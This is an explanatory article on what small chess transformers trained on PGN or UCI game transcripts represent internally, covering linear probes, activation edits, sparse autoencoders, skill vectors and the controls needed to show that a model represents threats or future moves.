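# What chess transformers trained on game transcripts represent about threats and future moves

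## What are transcript-trained chess models, and how can one look inside them?

A transcript-trained chess model is a neural network trained on the written records of many chess games to predict how each record continues. It learns chess only from this text and never receives the board, the rules or a reward for winning. These models are transformers, the design behind language models such as GPT, but they are very small. The two best studied have 25 million and 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They still play almost entirely legal moves, at the level of a modest club player. Researchers find them useful to study because, for any position, a program can list exactly where every piece stands and what each side could capture next, and researchers can then look for the same information inside the network.

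### Chess as text

The usual text format for chess games is Portable Game Notation (PGN). Letters a to h name the columns of the board and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, counted from White's side. One of the games in Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, opens like this:

`1.d4 d5 2.c4 Nc6 3.cxd5 Qxd5 4.Nc3 Qxd4 5.e3 Qxd1+`

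Each turn starts with a number and a full stop, followed by White's move and then Black's. A ply is one player's move, so these five turns contain ten plies. A square on its own, such as d4, means that a pawn moved there. Capital letters stand for the other pieces (N for knight, B for bishop, R for rook, Q for queen, K for king). An x marks a capture, a plus sign marks a check (an attack on the enemy king), and a # marks checkmate. The last entry therefore means that Black's queen captures on d1 and gives check. Sometimes an extra letter is needed to show which piece moved. For example, Rab8 means that the rook on the a column moved to b8, where another rook could also have moved.

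The string omits many details of the game. Nc3 gives the knight's destination but not its origin, and Qxd1+ doesn't show that the piece Black captured was White's queen. To find these details, one must replay the game from the first move.

Training works on units of text called tokens. In Chess-GPT, the pair of models central to this subject, each character is one token, and 32 different characters are enough to write any game. At each point in a game record, the model outputs 32 probabilities, one for each character that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the character that did come next. It does this by reducing a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the correct character a probability of 1/2 and about 4.6 if it gave it 1/100. Every character of every game is a training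 example, so the string above supplies about fifty.

Some of these predictions are trivial, such as the full stop after the turn number, but others depend on the position on the board. After `5.e3 Qxd1`, the next character is a plus sign if the queen on d1 attacks White's king, and otherwise usually a space. To predict it well, a model needs information about where the king is and whether any piece stands between it and the queen. The marks in PGN thus make detecting a few kinds of threat a direct part of the training task.

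Other models read a barer notation, which comes from the Universal Chess Interface (UCI) and writes each move as a starting square and an ending square. The same ten plies become:

`d2d4 d7d5 c2c4 b8c6 c4d5 d8d5 b1c3 d5d4 e2e3 d4d1`

The UCI moves here contain no piece names and no marks for capture or check, so the queen's capture on d1 looks like any other move. Most UCI models treat each square as one token, so the ten plies take 20 tokens, compared with 50 for Chess-GPT. The notation also affects how to interpret a model's internal representations. If a PGN model represents that a king is in check, it may only have copied the plus sign it just read, whereas a UCI model has no such sign to copy.

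Both kinds differ from board-input networks, which receive the current position directly. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero contains one, and Maia-3, which imitates human players, is another. According to *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, Maia-3 takes 64 tokens as input, one per square, and in a single pass produces probabilities for 4,352 moves and an estimate of win, draw or loss. *Chessformer*, a general design for chess networks, also uses the squares as tokens. A transcript-trained model has to work out the position from the moves, and it isn't trained to estimate who is winning.

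### The main models

Language models had played chess from text before anyone studied what they represented. In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) took a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, already trained on ordinary text, trained it further on PGN games, and studied how it played. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) were the first to study how well such models track the board, in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, which first circulated in 2021. They used the 12-layer architecture of the smallest GPT-2 but trained it from scratch on 200,000 games in UCI notation. They chose UCI because it let them test the model's board tracking using only its next-token predictions. If the token f1 is added to the moves of a game so far, the model's next prediction is the square to which the piece on f1 will move. If that piece is a bishop and the model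 predicts g1, which no bishop can reach from f1, the model has made a tracking error.

Earlier researchers had found a representation of the board in a model of the game Othello when they trained it on random synthetic games, but they got poor results when they trained it on about 130,000 human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024), an independent researcher, suspected that the cause was a shortage of data and turned to chess, where human games are plentiful. Karvonen trained 8-layer and 16-layer versions of Chess-GPT on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Training the 8-layer version took 72 hours on one consumer graphics card.

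To measure the models' strength, Karvonen had them play Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, at its weakest setting, which is rated roughly 1300 Elo. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75%. Counting a draw as half a win, the 8-layer model scored 46% and the 16-layer model 64%. The models can take in only 1,023 characters, or about 92 turns, so Karvonen stopped long games at turn 90 and gave the win to whichever side Stockfish judged to be more than a pawn ahead. Memorizing whole games does not explain the scores, because in a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn.

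The later models went back to UCI. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on the 94 million games that Lichess hosted in June 2023. The model rarely makes illegal moves, and most of them come just after a pawn promotion, which accounts for about one token in a thousand. Gillin (2026), in *ChessGPT*, used only about 40,000 games, all between players rated 1800 or more. This model is unrelated to Karvonen's, though the names are easily confused. Gillin says it plays like someone who has just learned the rules. It finds occasional forks but overlooks free pieces.

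| Model | Notation | Size | Training games | Legal moves | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshniwal and colleagues | UCI | 12 layers | 200,000 | 97.7% | not measured |
| Chess-GPT, small (Karvonen) | PGN | 8 layers, 25M parameters | 16 million | 99.6% | 46% against Stockfish level 0 |
| Chess-GPT, large (Karvonen) | PGN | 16 layers, 50M parameters | 16 million | 99.8% | 64% against Stockfish level 0 |
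| Davis and colleagues | UCI | 12 layers | 94 million | 99.9% | not measured |
| Gillin | UCI | 12 layers, 88M parameters | about 40,000 | high, lower late in the game | beginner, by informal play |

The legal-move figures are not strictly comparable. The 97.7% comes from a test that was harder than ordinary play because Toshniwal and colleagues used only positions more than 50 moves into the record and only pieces other than pawns. But it was also easier because they supplied the starting square and asked only for the ending square.

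These models are trained to predict the next move, not to win. Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, point out that Toshniwal's model therefore plays better when the game so far looks like the work of strong players and worse when it looks weak. After 1.e4, Gillin's model assigns 25% probability to the Sicilian (c7c5), 24% to e7e5 and 18% to e7e6, which roughly matches how often people play them. Such a model can therefore contain information about a good move and still rank a bad one higher, if the players would probably have chosen the bad one.

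### The residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector has 512 numbers in Chess-GPT and 768 in the 12-layer model of Davis and colleagues. It passes through the layers in order. In each layer, attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes the vector at each token separately. Both add their results to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into a score for each possible next token.

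Some attention heads follow the notation very closely. Davis and Sukthankar averaged the behaviour of all 144 attention heads in Toshniwal's model over the openings of 1,000 games. The most common regular pattern, found in 20 heads, was to attend to one player's past moves and skip the other's. Seven heads attended only to starting squares or only to ending squares. These patterns show which earlier tokens a head attends to, but not what the model has computed from them by the time it chooses a move. Finding that out requires reading the residual stream itself.

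### Probes and interventions

The standard tool for reading it is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the model, runs games through it, saves the vectors at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict a known fact from them. For the contents of one square, Karvonen's probe is

P = softmax(A · W)

Here A is the vector of 512 activations after a given layer, and W is a trained matrix of 512 rows and 13 columns. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each of the six piece types in each colour. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving P, a list of 13 probabilities. Each square has its own W at each layer. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the model had seen.

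The point in the transcript where the vector is taken also matters, because the board position isn't clearly defined partway through a move, such as after the f of Nf3. For White's turns, Karvonen took the vector at the full stop after the turn number, just before White's move begins.

Researchers use a linear probe because it is too simple to work out the position from the game record by itself. The position on the board is not a linear function of the characters in the record, so if the probe can read the position from the model, the model must have done most of the computation. As a check, they apply the same probe to an untrained copy of the model with random weights, which shows how much the probe can recover when the model has learned nothing.

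Davis and colleagues draw on the wider literature to identify two weaknesses of probes. Probes can only confirm properties that a researcher thought to label, and a probe may accurately read a fact from the activations even if the model doesn't use that fact.

An intervention addresses the second weakness. One changes the activations while the model is running and watches whether its output changes as predicted. In the simplest form,

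x′ = x + αp

where x is the residual-stream vector at some layer, p is a direction that stands for a property, α is a number that sets how hard to push (negative to remove the property), and x′ is the vector that the next layer receives in place of x. The direction can come from a probe: the column of W for "my pawn" on c2 is a vector of 512 numbers, and subtracting it should erase that pawn from the model's board while the text still includes it. If the model then stops moving the pawn and plays moves that would be legal without it, the probe had found something the model uses. This worked for Chess-GPT in most cases. The direction can also come from averages. Karvonen subtracted the mean activations over 2,000 games by weak players from those over 2,000 games by strong ones to obtain a direction for skill.

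The size of α needs tuning. Davis and colleagues found that small values changed almost nothing and very large ones produced nonsense. They also tried random vectors of the same length as a control, since any large enough disturbance will change the output. A related method, activation patching, replaces some activations with those from a different input, so the researcher doesn't have to construct a direction.

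### Sparse autoencoders and the vocabulary of threats

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts to find the directions without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large stock:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, or feature, and b is a constant vector. Each f is how strongly that feature is active, and is never negative. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activity, so most of the f's are zero for any one position. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 of these sparse autoencoders on the 8-layer Chess-GPT, with 4,096 or 8,192 features to describe vectors of 512 numbers. A person then looks at when each feature is active and tries to name it. One was active when the player to move had a knight on f3, another when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. Many others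 only reflected whether certain characters were present in the transcript.

The rook feature concerns a threat, which is a capture, check or mate that a player could carry out if the opponent did nothing about it. A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it, and its owner must respond at once. A fork is an attack by one piece on two targets. *Fork around and find out part 2* defines a knight fork as one knight move that attacks two valuable pieces together. A piece is pinned when moving it would expose something behind it. Karvonen and colleagues count only pins against the king, where moving the piece would be illegal, though chess players use the word more widely.

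### The question of search

All of these properties describe the current position. A person choosing a move usually also imagines positions that could follow. Karvonen first described Chess-GPT in a January 2024 blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*. Its list of future work began, "My immediate thought is to look for some sort of internal tree search." When playing chess, Karvonen considered a range of moves and then the opponent's replies to each. Karvonen asked whether Chess-GPT makes a similar calculation when it predicts the next character, and thought this was plausible because the model was already the better player.

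The proposal covers both look-ahead and search. Look-ahead means representing moves or positions later in a line of play and using them to choose the present move. Search is look-ahead that generates several lines, evaluates the resulting positions and compares them. Chess-GPT would have to do either within 8 or 16 layers for each character it writes, though it could reuse what it had computed at earlier characters.

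## What do the models represent about the board and the players?

By the later layers, Chess-GPT's activations contain nearly the whole board, which is close to the starting position a search would need. They also contain an estimate of how strong the players are. Editing either representation changes the moves the model writes, but it is less clear how dependably the board representation guides those moves. This matters for threats, which depend on several squares at once.

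### Reading the board

Karvonen's probes sort each square into the 13 classes described above, but they label a piece "mine" or "yours" instead of white or black, where "mine" means it belongs to the side about to move. Earlier research on Othello had found that linear probes worked with this coding, and Karvonen and colleagues note that linear probes on chess models also succeeded with mine and yours and failed with white and black. A likely reason is that the model can then use one computation to choose moves for both sides. Each layer needs two sets of 64 probes, one for White's turns and one for Black's. The finding may not hold for every model, since Davis and colleagues read white and black pieces from their UCI model with ordinary linear probes.

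The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model. On untrained copies, the same method reached 74.7% and 75.0%, because at least half of a chessboard is always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time, so a probe can get many squares right by guessing their usual contents. Guessing does less to raise the F1 scores for individual piece types, which run from 0.97 to nearly 1 in the trained models and from 0.47 to 0.68 in the untrained ones. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded empty squares and those unchanged since the start of the game, the probe's F1 score on the 8-layer model fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

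### From single squares to a whole position

Whether a rook on d1 attacks a queen on d8 depends on eight squares, because a piece on any square between them would block the attack. Whether the queen has a defender depends on still more. Karvonen does not report how often the probes get all 64 squares right at once, but one can estimate it. If errors were independent and equally likely on every square, the share of perfect boards would be

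0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77 for the 16-layer model, and 0.991⁶⁴ ≈ 0.56 for the 8-layer model.

A probe that misreads one square in 250 would make at least one error on about one board in four. For the eight squares between rook and queen, the same calculation gives probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93 that every square is read correctly.

The errors are probably not independent, but that can't lower the first figure by much. At 0.4% per square, a board contains 0.256 errors on average, so at most 25.6% of boards can contain an error and at least 74% must be perfect. If the errors cluster in a few difficult positions, the share of perfect boards is higher.

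Errors are likely to cluster somewhat in the same positions. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained several kinds of network to output the full position after every move, as 75 labels that cover the 64 squares plus castling rights, move counters and similar details. On human games, a transformer with 8 million parameters got 99.45% of the labels right. If its errors had been independent, 66% of positions would have been entirely correct, but 74% were. These networks learned from the correct board, which Chess-GPT never saw, so the comparison is only a rough guide. It suggests that the 16-layer Chess-GPT's true share of entirely correct positions is somewhat above 77%.

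Probes are also less accurate on occupied squares, which matter most for threats. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) probed a UCI model trained on Lichess games. Their probes classified 97.0% of all squares correctly, but only 91.8% of squares that held a piece or were predicted to hold one. The probes were biased towards predicting that squares were empty, increasingly so as the game went on.

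When a linear probe misreads a square, the model may still have that square right but store it in a form the probe can't pick up. The model could also represent a threat directly without having all the other squares right. One therefore can't use the accuracy of the board probes to predict the results of probes trained on the threats themselves.

### How the model works out the board

A sparse autoencoder that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the output of Chess-GPT's first layer recovered almost none of the board, with an F1 score of 0.01. Probe accuracy then climbs to its peak at layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer model. This surprised Karvonen, since it would seem more efficient to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. The deeper model takes twice as many layers to reach a slightly more accurate board. In the 12-layer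 model of Davis and colleagues, the peak comes between layers 7 and 8. The two Chess-GPT models have two and four layers left after their peaks, which limits any look-ahead that requires a finished board.

To determine what stands on a square, the model has to find the last move that put a piece there or took one away. PGN usually omits the square a piece came from, so after Nf3 the model has to infer that g1 is now empty, which requires having tracked which knight could reach f3. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, presented by Mei at a 2025 workshop, proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2 style model trained on PGN computes the board.

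Different move orders can lead to the same position, as 1.d4 d5 2.c4 and 1.c4 d5 2.d4 do, and any correct algorithm must give the same board for each. Davis and colleagues tested whether their model's activations reflect this. They collected groups of at least ten move sequences that ended in the same position, drawn from 200,000 sequences, and measured how closely the activation vectors within each group pointed in the same direction. The vectors were more alike than those of sequences in general at every layer, by about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the deepest.

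Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because sequences that reach the same position tend to share many moves. But this overlap alone would not obviously make the similarity grow with depth, so the result suggests that the model increasingly represents the position itself. One shouldn't expect the vectors to become identical, because the route to a position is also evidence about the players, and Chess-GPT, at least, uses that evidence.

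### Deleting a piece

To find out whether Chess-GPT uses the board that the probes read, Karvonen erased single pieces from it, in 5,000 positions:

1. Let the model choose its most probable move, say the white pawn from c2 to c3. This picks out a piece that matters. If one deleted a random piece, most of the model's moves would stay legal and the test would show little.
2. Take the pawn off a copy of the real board. This is the edited board, which serves only to judge the result.
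3. Subtract the probe's "my pawn on c2" direction from the residual stream at several layers, leaving the game record unchanged.
4. Sample five moves from the edited model, at random in proportion to its probabilities, and count how many are legal on the edited board.

Step 3 raised the share of legal moves on the edited board from 40.5% to 92.0% for the 16-layer model and from 41.0% to 90.4% for the 8-layer model. Without that step, the 16-layer model made illegal moves mostly because it kept moving the missing piece.

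The edit makes the 16-layer model treat the pawn's square as empty, rather than just making it less likely to move that pawn. On the original board, where the pawn still stands, only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore have been legal only with the pawn gone, such as a queen moving from d3 to c2.

The edit is crude, as it also made the other pawns less distinct in the probes' output. When Karvonen tuned the strength of the edit separately for each move until the result was legal, the success rate rose to about 98%, but that is an upper bound because the strength was chosen by checking whether the move was legal. In a blog post on the same experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen leaves open whether the remaining failures come from the editing method or from flaws in the model's representation of the board.

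Edits to one layer at a time show where the board has its effect. These are the success rates in the 8-layer model, to the nearest whole percent:

| Layer edited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 8 | 23 | 48 | 73 | 86 | 77 | 57 | 43 |

In the first two layers, the edit does worse than no edit, presumably because the model has not yet represented the board there and the large added vector only causes damage. At the last layer, it has almost no effect because there are no later layers to act on the change.

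Davis and colleagues repeated the test on their UCI model, with nearly 500,000 edits. They measured how much of the model's probability falls on legal tokens, which avoids the noise of sampling a few moves. After the probe edits, 88.8% of the probability fell on tokens that were legal on the edited board. The probe edits almost always changed the model's first choice, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged in 98.75% of cases.

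They could also move pieces. After e2e4 d7d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to White's e4 pawn capturing on d5. They then edited in the black pawns' arrangement after e7e5, with this vector:

u = W(d7) + W(e5) − W(d5) − W(e7)

Each W is the probe's direction for a black pawn on that square. After the edit, the white pawn on e4 could neither capture nor advance, and the model almost entirely stopped choosing it. Instead, it gave a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn. That move is legal, but human players usually bring out the g1 knight in this position, so the edited model may have followed the rules better than it predicted human play. Still, changing only the pawns' positions removed an available capture from the model's choices.

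Edits built from sparse autoencoders failed. Davis and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer, with 12,288 features, and their edits put about 41% of the model's probability on legal moves. This is about the same as the 41.0% the model scores on the edited board without any edit to its activations, because it keeps some probability on moves by other pieces. They suspect that the autoencoder mixes unrelated pieces and squares in one feature, since it learns only to reconstruct activations using few features. This is a good reason to prefer probes for editing the board, but it doesn't show whether some individual features track a threat.

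### Illegal moves despite a readable board

All of these models look reliable in ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether an opponent who makes only legal moves can steer a model into a mistake. They trained 24 models of 86 million parameters each on UCI records, varying the set of games and the training objective. The model closest to Chess-GPT was trained with plain next-token prediction on the same 16 million Lichess games, and 99.85% of its moves in ordinary test games were legal.

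The strongest opponent plays White. On each turn, it tries every legal move and plays the one after which the model gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply. It got the Lichess model to make an illegal move in just under 39% of games that began with an opening from the training data, 67% of games that began with 20 random plies, and 86% of those that began with 60. None of the 24 models was sound by the paper's definition, which requires a model's top prediction to be valid after every legal sequence of moves.

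Some of these failures are not illegal moves, because the opponent also succeeds if the model predicts that the game is over when it isn't. That error is understandable for a model trained on human games, most of which end early, by resignation or otherwise. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the strongest opponent succeeded 97.2% of the time but forced an illegal move in only 44.5% of games. The figures of 67% and 86% are therefore best read as upper limits on how often the Lichess model made an illegal move.

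Balogh and Jelasity also argue that, in most of their models, the board that a probe reads has no causal role in predicting the next move. They built another opponent that chooses whichever move most increases the probe's error. If the model used that board to choose its moves, this opponent should have provoked many illegal ones. After 60 random plies, it provoked an illegal move in 24.5% of games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 49.5%. Only 19% of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the board that the probe read.

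They also compared the gradients of the board probe's error and the next-token prediction error, which are the directions in which changing the last layer's activations would increase each error fastest. The two gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, where 1 would mean the same direction.

This seems to contradict the piece deletions, but the two sets of experiments looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where Karvonen's edit also had almost no effect. By that point, the model only has to produce scores for the next token, and any remaining board representation may be left over from earlier computation. Edits in the middle layers test the causal question more directly, and there the board representation clearly affects the moves. So the claim that it has no causal role is too strong for models like Chess-GPT.

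There is good evidence that a model can make illegal moves even when a probe can read the board from its activations. Balogh and Jelasity trained a version of the Lichess model together with a board probe. This raised the probe's accuracy from 97% to almost 100%, but the share of legal moves in ordinary games stayed at 99.83%. A model could likewise represent that its queen is under attack and still leave it there.

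### The players' skill

A good prediction of the next move depends on how strong the players are, but the transcripts don't include their ratings. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 Elo points, compared with 215 for a probe trained on an untrained model. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range would usually be close. Karvonen therefore switched to the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe classified 90.5% of players correctly with the 16-layer model and 88.6% with the 8-layer model, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% for untrained copies.

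Probes predict player skill most accurately at the last layer, while their accuracy on the board state peaks earlier. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate influences which move it selects in the last layers. The probe results support this order, but they don't show that the model represents a range of possible moves.

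Karvonen then added the skill vector, the direction for skill described above, at every token to make the model play like a strong player, or subtracted it to make the model play like a weak one. Each figure below is the model's score over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level. In half of the conditions, games began with 20 random moves.

| Model and opening | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
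|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting skill makes the model play worse, but this is the least informative result because many kinds of damage would do the same. Karvonen did check, though, that at least 98% of the model's moves stayed legal. In normal games, adding skill helps only a little. The average player in the training data was rated 1690, so the model was already imitating players better than itself.

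After openings of 20 random moves, the 16-layer model's score fell to 16.7%. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* suggests that the model may have been predicting weak play, rather than failing because it had only memorised familiar patterns. Players who make 20 random moves are probably bad at chess, so a good predictor should expect more bad moves from them. The skill probe's results fit this explanation, since it classified 99.4% of such games as the work of weak players. Adding the skill vector raised the model's score to 43.2%, recovering half of the drop. A vector taken from the probe's weights did nearly as well, at 42.2%, so the probe detects something that the model uses.

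The vector is the same in every position, so it can't contain the information that a particular bishop is undefended or that a particular check wins a rook. Whatever makes the moves better must come from the model itself, so Chess-GPT can find better moves in these strange positions than it normally plays. The larger model gained more, so it probably has more ability that it doesn't normally use. The improvement doesn't require search, because a model that had only learned which moves strong players tend to make in which kinds of position would improve in the same way.

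The vector may have failed to recover the other half because the edit was crude, or because the model is weaker in unfamiliar positions. Work on other networks makes the second explanation plausible. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model made more errors after random openings, even against an opponent that moved at random. Walker and Lyons's largest networks, trained specifically to output the position, got at least 99.95% of positions exactly right in human games, but between 96.6% and 99.0% in random games of the same length.

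It is also unclear whether the model already represents the better moves before the edit. It may represent the stronger move but rank it below the one that a weak player would choose, or the stronger move may appear only after the added vector changes what the later layers compute. Win rates are consistent with both possibilities, so telling them apart would require looking for the stronger move in the activations of the unedited model.

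## What must a probe beat before it shows a threat or a future move?

A good probe score alone is weak evidence that the model represents threats, because a threat can be computed from the board and Chess-GPT's activations already contain nearly the whole board. If a probe correctly detects that White can take Black's queen, either the model or the probe may have computed that from the positions of the pieces. Future moves have the same problem, since anyone who sees the board can guess many of them. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and compared with what.

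### What the model computes and what the probe computes

In one sense, the activations can't contain any information about threats that the transcript lacks, because the model only transforms the text. Anyone can replay the game from the transcript and list every pin. But the model can make that information easier to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare this to decryption. An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the plain text, but the topic is much harder to work out from it. They therefore measure usable information, which is whatever a chosen kind of probe can extract. With a linear probe, "the model represents pins" means that the model has transformed the transcript enough for a weighted sum of its activations to identify pins.

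A weighted sum alone can detect some properties better than others. The true board can be written as a vector b of 768 zeros and ones, with one entry for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares (a "one-hot" board). A linear probe on b adds up fixed weights for the pieces present and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. This is enough to detect "White has a queen", using a weight of 1 for a white queen on any square, 0 for everything else, and a threshold of ½. It is also enough for "a white knight attacks f7", which only requires a white knight on one of six squares.

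Linear probes can recover the board from Chess-GPT's activations x, so roughly b ≈ Mx for some matrix M. Any property that has suitable weights v on the board then comes free:

v · b ≈ v · (Mx) = (vM) · x

The right-hand side is itself a linear probe on the activations. It would detect that White has a queen even if the model never represented that fact separately from the contents of the 64 squares.

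Pins are different. Put black knights on d5 and h5, and leave the d and h files otherwise empty except for a white rook and the black king:

| White rook | Black king | Pinned knight |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | d8 | d5 |
| h1 | h8 | h5 |
| d1 | h8 | none |
| h1 | d8 | none |

Each placement of the rook and each placement of the king occurs once in the top two rows and once in the bottom two. The two boards with a pin therefore have the same total weight as the two without, whatever the weights are, and no threshold can separate them. The same argument applies to forks, with a similar set of four boards. A linear probe on the board can still beat chance, for example by learning that pins are more common while the queens and bishops remain, but it can't determine exactly which boards have a pin or a fork. A weighted sum can only approximate attacks by bishops, rooks and queens, because they depend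 on the squares along the way being empty.

If a linear probe detects pins much better from the activations than from the board position, the model has already combined information from several squares. But it may still lack a feature for pins. The model might represent which squares each bishop attacks in order to predict legal moves, and the probe might detect pins by adding up several such intermediate results.

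A network can also mix squares together without any training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a random network with enough features. In the paper's simulation, where the properties were two numbers, about 100 random features were enough to read them nearly perfectly. Chess-GPT has 512 activations at each layer. Random features may well fail on pins, which are a much harder target than two numbers, but this needs checking.

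### The controls

The untrained baseline is the probe's score on random features from an untrained copy of the model. Beating it shows that the score doesn't come only from the architecture, the input text and the probe's own training. It doesn't show that the model represents threats, because the untrained copy doesn't track the board and a trained model could beat it just by encoding where the pieces are.

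Ruling that out requires a second probe of the same kind, trained on the true board vector b. If the probe trained on activations scores no higher than the one trained on b, the encoded board is enough to explain its score. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for DeepMind's self-taught chess program in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They could predict many human chess concepts more accurately from the network's inner layers than from its input, so the network had computed something relevant. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports a linear probe for pins, in another network that takes the board as input, that outperforms baselines using the board, an untrained model and random labels. The two probes must be equally powerful, because a large enough network given b would find every pin, and scoring below it would show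 nothing about the model. Belinkov calls such a comparison a skyline, or upper bound.

Another possible source of the score is the move about to be played. Chess-GPT's training task is to predict that move, so its activations should contain information about it, and a "fork available" signal might just mean that a knight is about to move. The author of *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* names this as the most important possible confounder in the Maia-3 work, because a knight move was the best move in every position studied. Similarly, a probe for the opponent's reply may read off the coming move and infer the reply from it. The control is to give the probe this move as well as the board. Hewitt and colleagues' procedure then measures what the activations add:

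gain = score(B and x) − score(B alone)

Here B is the board plus the coming move. This test is better than comparing separate probes on B and the activations x. If the probe on B predicted only the obvious replies and the probe on x only the unusual ones, the probe on B would score higher even though x added something new.

Shuffled labels test how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising each word's label. They call the difference between a probe's scores on the real and random tasks its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its score on the real task was much weaker evidence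 about the language model.

Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences, and chess positions have the same problem because most never recur. One could give each distinct position a random label, but this would mainly detect memorised openings. Scores on a control task also depend on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on a random task fell substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one.

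A probe can use the move number to predict many properties of a position. Players lose the right to castle as the game goes on, and Karvonen and colleagues could predict castling rights from an untrained copy of Chess-GPT with an F1 score of 0.89. The score of the first-layer autoencoder, which recovered almost none of the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52 when they also counted pieces still on their starting squares. Shuffling the labels only among positions with the same move number controls for this, because it keeps whatever the move number predicts and destroys the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design for steps in a language model's reasoning. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gets a similar effect by swapping whole sequences of labels. On a task with nested brackets, its control probes scored about 24%, the score expected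 from the place in the sequence, while the real probes scored 100%.

Base rates affect even the F1 score, which people often use to avoid their influence. If a property holds in a share p of positions, a probe that always predicts yes has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.10 for a property found in 5% of positions and 0.89 for one found in 80%.

For moves, the base rate is how often people play them. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compared legal moves that block a check with illegal alternatives. Ranking moves only by their frequency in the training games put the legal move first in 56.1% of pairs, compared with 77.2% for a small chess model trained only on games without checks. The paper also cancels base rates with a test that uses two boards and two moves, each legal on only one of the boards. The test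 measures whether the model's preference between the moves shifts the right way from one board to the other, so a ranking that ignores the board scores exactly 50%.

Similar positions also tend to have similar best moves. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) found that a random legal move solves 5.5% of chess puzzles, while copying the move from the most similar training puzzle solves 18.6%. When they changed one piece so that the best move changed too, copying gave the new move only 6.7% of the time. A probe for future moves should pass the same kind of test.

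Finally, the notation may already contain the answer, as when a plus sign marks a check in PGN. One can probe before the model reads the sign, or use a model trained on UCI notation, which omits it. A more general control is a classifier trained on the recent text alone. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model has seen a test in training, requires this baseline to be the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences in the text. The baseline is strong for future moves. The models in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) predict human moves from at most four tokens of history, without the board position.

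### When a probe fails

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one that survives these controls, because it shows only that this kind of probe couldn't recover the property at this token and layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes, so part of the structure was present in a form that the linear probes missed.

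In chess, a non-linear probe only partly solves this problem. A flexible enough probe could compute the pins itself from activations that encode the board almost perfectly, so its success would be hard to interpret.

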